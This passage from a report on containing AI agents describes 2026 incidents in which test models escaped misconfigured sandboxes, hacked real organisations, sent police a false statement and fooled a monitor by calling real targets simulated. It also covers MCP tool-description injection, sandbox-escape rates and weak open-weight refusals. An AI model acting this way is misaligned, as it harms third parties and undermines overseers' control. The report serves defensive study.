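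Some of its false alarms come from the same lack of context. A search through a folder opens every file in it, including secret ones, and system calls don't show whether the agent used their contents. Tether treats the contents as used and blocks what the agent does next. This caused 17 of the 74 mistakes. Another 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which a cautious operator might want to block anyway.

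## Test environments of 2026 that were wrongly believed to be closed

Kairos and Tether confine an agent only if its environment has no other way out. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had wrongly assumed this about some of its own tests. It had told Claude models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines the models used, which an outside company had set up, were online.

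The tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems. Each model had to break into a machine built for the exercise and retrieve a hidden piece of text, a format known as "capture the flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in three of these exercises ended up on the open internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

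### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. According to Green (2026) in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through a shared service, the environment's only permitted outside connection, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

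Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found the three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Even a rate this low matters, because laboratories repeat such tests many thousands of times.

The set of 141,006 runs was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to review the incidents. They included a fourth incident, from January.

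Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test of such a large search.

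### What the prompt could and couldn't do

The prompts described a boundary that nothing enforced, and the description may have made matters worse. If a model is told it has no internet access and then finds a company's website, one obvious explanation is that the website is part of the simulation. The models often gave this explanation in their written reasoning and carried on. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

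In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that its environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped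 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, had stopped on its own in the original run after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most of the repeated runs. How well a stated boundary works therefore depends on the model and partly on chance, while a closed network connection would have stopped all the models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in such prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left the network open by mistake, which would make the description false.

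### Why nobody noticed

Neither company had properly checked the connection before the tests began. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. One simple part of such a check is to run a program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside address. If it gets an answer, the environment is open. If it gets no answer, that route is closed but others may be open, so a thorough check has to test them too.

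Two companies split responsibility for the boundary. Irregular, the outside evaluator, built the environments, and Anthropic supplied the models and wrote the prompt that described the environments as offline. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, describes it as a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic decided to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. That seems right, because anyone who tells a model it is offline should be able to show that this is true.

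The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally ships with them, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do and the filters would have interfered. This left the configuration of the environment as almost the only protection. When Anthropic later ran its cybersecurity classifiers on the three transcripts from July, they triggered on the instructions, before the model had done anything.

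Anthropic also tested whether other safeguards would have caught the three incidents.

| Safeguard, tested afterwards | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, scoring actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
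| Monitor that reviews transcripts after the run | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of attack actions flagged | Incident flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

The cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three, because a single flag is enough to end a session. Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because it is instructed to allow ordinary capture-the-flag exercises and this run looked like one.

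More worryingly, the 1% in the last row arose because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor, also a language model, accepted this. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the decision to hide Claude's explanations from the classifier in auto mode. In the research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident without the model's own account of it.

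Finally, the discoveries came very late. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months afterwards, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a live monitor to raise an alarm, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the tests ended. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning.

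### The new rules for test environments

At the end of August, Anthropic adopted a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to them too. Cybersecurity tests should by default run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the harness calls the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, so an agent that searches its environment can't find them or take them with it if it gets out.

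The remaining connection still needs protection, as the OpenAI incident and the Claude Cowork leak showed. A connection to a model is narrower than a general service for downloading software, but testers would also need to switch off the provider's own tools, as an operator of Kairos would.

Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before starting work, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this test without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. One short attempt wouldn't be enough, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

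Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another one. Several of the incidents began this way. Fixing a broken exercise therefore removes one reason for a model to look outside the test environment.

During a test run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should stop the run and alert a person if the model exceeds the agreed scope. Anthropic built a classifier for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found several more sandboxes with configuration errors that models had used, but no outside systems were compromised.

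### The October decision on internet access

The August rules allowed exceptions for tests that need the internet. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had done things it should not have on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found that their effects were minimal.

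Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed two months later.

Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to cybersecurity. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports that the restriction applies to internal evaluations, although some of the cases came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

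These cases were at least partly failures of authorization. A list of approved websites allows a false statement to the police as readily as a harmless form if both go to an approved site. In August the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a similar problem in its own tests, where Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose designers had restricted which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change.

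Anthropic disconnected its tests from the live web, so it didn't have to judge each action. This made the tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on the live web than on a copy of it. A laboratory can accept that in a test, but a customer who wants an agent to book flights needs it to use the live web.

### Is sandboxing enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked this question in September, mostly to assess other people's arguments. Many security specialists think the incidents were ordinary failures with ordinary remedies. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

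Anthropic's incidents fit this view well. The models left through an open connection, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's security was also poor in ways that had little to do with AI. According to Green, one of its teams saw a warning sign in late May and did nothing, and when OpenAI acted in early July, it rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks.

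The opposing argument is that capable models make ordinary precautions inadequate. OpenAI's agents had also used previously unknown flaws, which timely patching could not have fixed. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test published in August by the security company Trail of Bits. The model GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of a standard virtual machine often enough to convince the tester that off-the-shelf virtual machines have too many exploitable features to contain such an agent. This casts doubt on designs like Kairos, which assume that the virtual machine will contain the agent. Anthropic's May report that established isolation software had been dependable in its products predates this test.

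Anthropic's four incidents can't settle the disagreement between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, because the models never had to defeat a closed sandbox. The incidents are strong evidence that companies need to check their environments, but almost no evidence of how well a properly closed one would hold. AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the two groups. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a company can close its network properly and also train its models not to look for gaps.

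That training seems to help, but the results depend on the test. In one set of simulated programming tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though once outside they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

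O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A prompt can therefore usefully supplement an enforced boundary. But a 96% reduction from one case in three would still leave about one in 75, too many for a laboratory that runs thousands of tests and has no other barrier.

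Green also raises a problem that stronger isolation of each agent would not solve. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes but could leave instructions for one another in a shared store, and that these changed what the recipients did. Agents that read email or shared documents have a similar channel, and closing it would make the agents useless. An instruction that gets each agent to pass it on could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI's researchers have shown that such instructions can work, although Green had not seen one in the wild.

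## The Model Context Protocol: tool calls to servers that other parties run

Anthropic's test environments depended on two companies, but an agent in everyday use may depend on many more, because each of its tools can run on somebody else's server. Most agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for the messages between them. The accounts vendor can support this one format instead of writing a separate connection for every mail provider and bank.

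Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. A year later it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP had 10,000 active servers by then, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board controls the money, and the protocol's maintainers make the technical decisions. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan the next one for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

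### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between three kinds of program. The host is the application the user runs, which includes the harness. A server offers tools and can be a program on the same computer or a remote service. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that communicates only with that server. The accounts assistant would have one client each for the mail provider, the supplier records and the bank.

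The host first asks each server for a list of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the reply, which gives every tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments it takes. The harness puts this information into the model's input. When the model asks for a supplier's details, the host sends the server a call like this one, shown without some required details about the client:

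```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "look_up_supplier",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "paper supplier"}}}
```

The server returns:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Account on file: 12345678"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The harness adds the account number to the model's input and runs the model again, as it would after any other tool call.

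### Why the edge becomes hard to draw

The server's owner writes both the tool descriptions and the tool results that enter the model's input. A description enters before the model calls any tool, and it can affect the model even if the model never uses that tool. It may also have a privileged position. OpenAI's software puts tool definitions in the system message, so a third party's description can end up next to the vendor's own standing instructions.

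Under MCP's design, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to "see into" another. But the model reads the tool descriptions from all the servers in one sequence, so text from one server can change how the model uses another. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes such a case. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although the two servers had no connection.

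The malicious server had shown a harmless description when the user installed it and changed the description after its second use. MCP allows tool lists to change. A server should notify any client that has subscribed to such changes, but the rules for tools do not require the host to ask the user again. The NSA found that servers users already trusted could often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval.

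A tool's name may not be enough to identify it, because tool names need to be unique only within one server, and two servers may have the same name. According to the NSA, some agents looked up tools by name in public registries, and attackers used matching names to get their own code loaded. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's security, also lists open tool registries among the protocol's supply-chain risks.

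A server may also call other services. The supplier lookup could query a credit agency or use another language model to tidy up an address, and its reply to the host would look the same as if it hadn't. Older versions of MCP also let a server request text from the host's model, a feature called sampling. The July version advises developers against using sampling in new software, but it will keep working for at least a year.

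Sun and colleagues left open whether an agent's tools are part of its system. For MCP, it seems sensible to draw the system's boundary at the client, because the vendor controls the client and can't inspect what happens behind the server. A tool description from the server then counts as outside text, even though the model receives it alongside the vendor's instructions.

### What the specification requires

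In specifications of this kind, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore if they have a good reason.

| Subject | Requirement | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| User consent | None in the rules for tools | A person should be able to refuse any call and should confirm sensitive ones |
| Access tokens | A server that uses them must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on | Whether to use authorization at all |
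| Tool annotations | Clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Which servers to trust |
| Changes to tools | Servers must return the current list on request | Servers should notify subscribed clients; the host decides whether to ask the user again |
| Inputs and outputs | Servers must validate inputs and sanitize outputs | Clients should show the user a call's arguments before sending them |

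The row on consent omits a difference in wording. The overview of the November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), stated that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The current rules for tools recommend having a human in the loop but don't specify how to involve one, so a host can comply with these rules while letting a classifier approve most calls, as Claude Code now does by default. A strict rule might not have protected users much anyway, because they approve so many prompts without reading them.

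An access token is a string that proves to a server that the user has granted a client access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) binds each token to one server. If the supplier-lookup server leaked its token, a thief could not use it to make payments at the bank, because the bank's server would have to reject it. If the lookup server needs data from a credit agency, it has to use a separate token that the agency accepts.

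These rules prevent a server from misusing authority that the user granted for something else, which is one kind of confused deputy. They don't help against the kind that prompt injection creates, because a valid token doesn't show whether the user or an attacker wanted the payment.

Authorization is also optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends the token rules for servers that clients reach over the web and advises against them for servers that run as local programs. The NSA reviewed the previous version and found that many implementations had no authentication.

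Annotations are optional labels that describe how a tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data. If a host uses them to decide which calls need approval, a malicious server could label a payment tool as read-only to avoid approval. The rule against trusting them is sound, but the host or its user still has the hard task of deciding which servers to trust. It is also odd that a host must distrust a label but may still give the model a paragraph of description from the same server.

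MCP can't enforce any of these rules. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation to that effect, and an attacker who runs a server will ignore the rules for servers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argued that the July version moves still more of the enforcement to developers and platform operators. For example, that version has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember a batch of payments returns a reference number, which the model includes in later calls. According to the specification, such a number "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it.

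### ARM: a proxy in front of every server

An operator can place a monitor between the agent and all its servers instead of relying on each server's owner. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a prototype called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). ARM offers the agent the same tools as the real servers, checks each call and forwards the ones it allows. Its code is short enough to examine, at about 910 lines, and its decisions don't depend on a language model that an email could manipulate.

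ARM puts every call through four checks, in this order:

1. Fixed limits block very long arguments, protected file paths, text that looks like a password or access key, and more than 100 calls to one tool in a session. They also block a tool whose input schema has changed since its first use.
2. A provenance check traces where the call's data came from and whether the call followed a refusal.
3. Rules derived from the tool's schema restrict fields that attackers often use to carry data out. An optional text field, for instance, can hold at most 50 characters.
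4. The operator's own rules set which tools the agent may use, how often and with what values.

A refusal by any check is final, so ARM allows a call only if it passes all four. The order of the checks affects how much work ARM does before a refusal and which reason it records, but not which calls it allows.

The check for changed schemas would not by itself have stopped the WhatsApp attack. In MCP, a tool's description is a separate field from its input schema, so an owner could rewrite the description without changing the schema. To catch this, an operator would also have to record the description and ask for approval when it changed.

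For the provenance check, ARM ranks sources in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool results, trusted tool results, the user's messages and the system's instructions. This puts descriptions at the bottom, almost the reverse of their place in OpenAI's format. A call gets the level of the least trusted data that contributed to it, however many steps earlier:

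trust(call) = min(trust of every piece of data that led to it)

Suppose the accounts assistant takes the account number from the supplier records, which the vendor has marked as trusted, and the amount from the emailed invoice. The payment gets the email's level, which is below ARM's default threshold, so ARM refuses it. ARM would still refuse it if a tool reformatted the email first. This would stop a theft that relies on an altered invoice, but it would also block payment of every genuine one. A CaMeL policy that looks only at labels has the same problem. Chinaei leaves open how a trusted check, such as comparing the amount with an order, might safely raise a value's level.

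ARM also requires information about which earlier results went into a call. The published algorithm assumes this information is available, but a proxy has access only to the call's arguments, and the model may have reworded the data before passing it on. Kairos has the same difficulty with rewritten values.

Chinaei tested ARM on three attacks written by hand. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each decision took under a millisecond. However, Chinaei designed each attack to require a feature that the simpler version lacked, and the tests did not use a live language model. Chinaei gives no figure for how many harmless calls ARM would refuse, which is what an operator would most want to know about such a strict monitor.

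### Information in a refusal

The more original part of Chinaei's work concerns information that leaks through a refusal. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent try to read an employee's salary record, and a monitor refuses the request. The refusal may still reveal that the record exists and is protected. If the agent then mentions this in a message to an outsider, a system that tracks data will not flag the message, because no data came out of the record. Chinaei calls this "causality laundering" and classes it with the covert channels that Lampson described.

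One refusal reveals very little. But an attacker who can get the agent to make *n* attempts, each of which the monitor allows or refuses, could distinguish between up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten attempts could distinguish between as many as 1,024 possibilities, enough to start mapping which records a firm protects. *Trident* counts failed calls against a budget for a similar reason.

There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Chinaei cites an experiment in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that somebody was monitoring them, but demonstrates the leak itself in only one constructed case. There, an agent tries to read a protected password file and then sends a message that the file exists. ARM refuses the first call under a fixed rule about file paths, before anything has looked for the file, and would have refused it even if the file didn't exist. The refusal therefore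 reveals only the rule. This suggests that a monitor should, where possible, refuse on grounds that don't depend on the secret.

ARM has no access to the model's reasons for making a call, so it treats the next call after a refusal as possibly influenced by that refusal and refuses it too. Chinaei accepts that this will block some harmless calls and may miss a leak that comes several steps later. But the published algorithm, followed literally, would refuse every later call in the session, because each refusal would taint the call after it. A usable version would need some way to end the chain, perhaps by restricting only calls that send information outside.

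### No other path

ARM can mediate only the calls that reach it. Its guarantee holds only if it is the sole route from the agent to the tools, which Chinaei says depends on correct deployment and not on code alone. A shell tool breaks this condition if a script can contact the bank directly. So does a web search that the model provider runs on its own servers. ARM also can't observe a server's calls to other services.

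MCP may soon add another path. In November 2026 its maintainers published a draft extension for large files. The client gives the server a file's details and then transfers the contents straight to storage, so they don't have to pass through the model. A proxy that reads only MCP messages could therefore check the file's size and type but not its contents. Under the draft, the host first gets the user's approval, or applies a policy if no user is present.

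Access tokens can help prevent an agent from bypassing the proxy. If the operator keeps the bank's token in the proxy and off the agent's machine, a script that contacts the bank's server directly has no token to present. The proxy needs its own token anyway, because MCP forbids it to pass on the one it receives. A sealed environment such as Kairos's could then block the remaining connections.

The July version also made simple proxies easier to build. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the message, so a gateway can refuse all calls to a payment tool without reading the message. The gateway would still have to read the arguments to check the payee. A server's developer can also copy arguments into headers, but the specification advises against this for sensitive ones. The NSA wrote in May that proxies designed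 for MCP were still limited and maturing, and advised caution with sensitive data.

### OpenClaw

A vendor that sells an accounts assistant can require every call to go through a proxy, but each user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, decides whether to use one. Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* says that OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging services, has lasting memory, and can run code and scheduled tasks. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 changed the agent's plugins, memory and security, among other things.

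A small firm's owner could use OpenClaw in place of the vendor's assistant. The owner sends a WhatsApp message from a phone, and OpenClaw receives it on the office computer. OpenClaw then sends the conversation to a model provider, looks up the paper supplier on a server that a bookkeeping company runs, and sends a payment request to the bank's server. The firm may also have put a proxy in front of the two servers.

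| Party | What it can see | What it can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, tool calls, results and memory on the user's own machine | What happens inside the servers and at the model provider | Any call, by refusing it or switching the agent off |
| Model provider | All text sent to the model, including tool results, and the model's output | Whether the harness ran a call, and what a script did afterwards | The model's output, or the user's account |
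| Tool owner | Calls to its own server and its own requests to other services | The user's original request and calls to other owners' tools | Calls to its own tool |
| Proxy | Calls and results for every server behind it | The full conversation, and anything that takes another route | Any call that passes through it |

The user's row describes what a user could see, but few people read the records on their machine, and those records may be incomplete. The NSA reported that many MCP implementations kept minimal logs or none. The model provider's view is also less complete than the table suggests, because the user can switch to another provider halfway through a job. If the user runs a downloaded model, the provider's row doesn't apply.

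Suppose the bookkeeping company buys its account numbers from a data firm, and a thief has altered the paper supplier's entry there. The user and the model provider see an ordinary account number. The proxy can confirm that the number in the payment matches the number from the lookup. The bookkeeping company has a record of the lookup but doesn't know that a payment followed, and the bank receives a correct request with a valid token. Only the data firm could discover the change, and it doesn't know the user exists. The money would go to the thief even if each party applied its own checks correctly.

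An investigator with everyone's records could trace the error quickly. But without a common reference, it would be hard even to show that the lookup, the model's output and the payment belonged to the same job.

### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would supply that common reference. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about that instance, including any safety certificates and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

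MCP has only a weak version of this. Every request must include the client software's name and version, which the software fills in itself. Thousands of OpenClaw users could appear under the same name, and any of them could change it.

If the agent had a proper identifier, the bank in the example could attach it to the payment, and the bookkeeping company could attach it to the lookup. If the owner later disputed the payment, investigators could match the two records and ask the data firm about the entry. An identifier mainly helps people find the cause afterwards and block an agent that keeps causing trouble. It wouldn't have prevented the payment, because an agent keeps the same identifier when it acts on false data or an injected instruction.

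*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one of a set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems would tie an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with one another, and help detect and undo harm. An agent's number would be far more useful to the bank if it were tied to a legally responsible person, because the bank would know whom to hold to account.

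It would also make the number more dangerous to privacy. If the firm's agent shows the same number everywhere, any two tool owners can combine their records and learn whom the firm pays, what it reads and when it works. Showing each tool owner a different number prevents this, but then investigators can't match the records without the issuer's help. The issuer would hold a very sensitive list and could shut people out by refusing to issue numbers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss loss of privacy and concentration of power as drawbacks of making agents more visible. A reasonable compromise would be separate numbers that an issuer could link only for a specific incident, under rules about who may ask.

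Adoption may be the harder problem. An OpenClaw user can edit the software to leave the identifier out, so the scheme works only if tool owners turn away agents without one. Banks have good reasons to do that, because they already have to verify their customers' identities and they lose money to fraud, but a weather service has almost none and would lose users to a competitor that didn't require identifiers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider identifiers most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, as in financial transactions, which is also where adoption seems most likely. Even there, a user could have the agent pose as a person on the bank's ordinary website.

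In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. In a concept paper published the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how organisations could apply established identity and authorization methods, including the token system that MCP uses, to identify software and AI agents, limit their access and record what they do on a person's behalf.

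Building on systems that companies already run makes adoption more likely, and an employer can require its staff's agents to carry an identity. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, and the paper focused on agents within organisations. An employer can monitor and control those agents much more closely than anyone can monitor and control a copy of OpenClaw on a private computer.

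## Open-weight models: copies and derivatives beyond the developer's reach

If an OpenClaw user downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, no outside company sees what goes into the model or what comes out.

Businesses download models too. The accounts vendor might do so to save money or to keep its clients' invoices off another company's servers. The developer's filters and logging run on the developer's machines, so they don't come with the weights, and there is no account to ban. The vendor can install its own filters, but the developer has no technical way to make it do so.

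The developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because customers had access to the model but no copies of it. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have published a safer version, but the old one would have stayed on other people's machines. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that nobody can roll back all copies of a published model.

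Each new host then sets its own boundary around the model. One hosting company might scan requests and keep logs for a month, while another lets every request through and keeps no logs. By Sun and colleagues' test, these are two systems containing one model, like Fable and Mythos, except that no single company chose both sets of safeguards. A safety test of the first host's service would be a poor guide to the safety of the second's.

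### Hosted fine-tuning

If the vendor instead fine-tunes through the developer's online interface, it never holds the weights, and the derivative stays behind the developer's filters.

| Control | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | The developer can do it | Only the company doing the training can |
| Filtering and logging | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to |
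| Banning a user | The developer | The host, if there is one |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Each holder decides for its own copy |

Screening the customer's data isn't enough, because training on harmless text can also weaken a model's safeguards. The filters help because they are separate from the weights that the data changed. A probe is less separate, since fine-tuning can alter the activations it reads. The developer would therefore need to check that the probe still works on each derivative.

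Hosting companies can offer the same service for open-weight models and would then have the powers in the middle column. But a customer who dislikes one host's limits can take the same base weights to another.

Nobody has a complete count of derivatives, since a company can make one on its own computers without telling anyone.

### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because open models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude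 Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the laboratories' internal models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models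 released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has started to widen again.

A closed developer's restrictions therefore give defenders time before similar capabilities become widely available. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that anyone could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind.

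### What can travel with the weights

A downloaded model includes everything that training put into its parameters, including any tendency to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge. The developer can also publish a separate filter, but a host can leave it out.

Refusals in the leading open models are weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and filters around Claude may account for part of the difference. But SaferAI, an outside nonprofit, found similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it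 didn’t*.

Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A model that lacks a skill is safer than one that has it but declines to use it, provided the skill is hard to restore, which is doubtful here. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as the older Kimi K3 with more training on top, so Moonshot presumably made the reduction late in training. Anyone can also still download Kimi K3.

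Safeguards that developers add after the main training run tend not to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which several hundred steps (parameter updates) or fewer undid them. They also quote a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a more durable safeguard would have to act before the model acquires the ability.

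### Training a model without the dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, so they differed mainly in which documents were removed.

The filter worked in two stages. Software first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words common in sensitive biology papers. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and stayed in the training data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then examine the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole procedure used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

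In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% in the main training run and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, they applied the second stage to the final phase, which roughly halved the share removed there.

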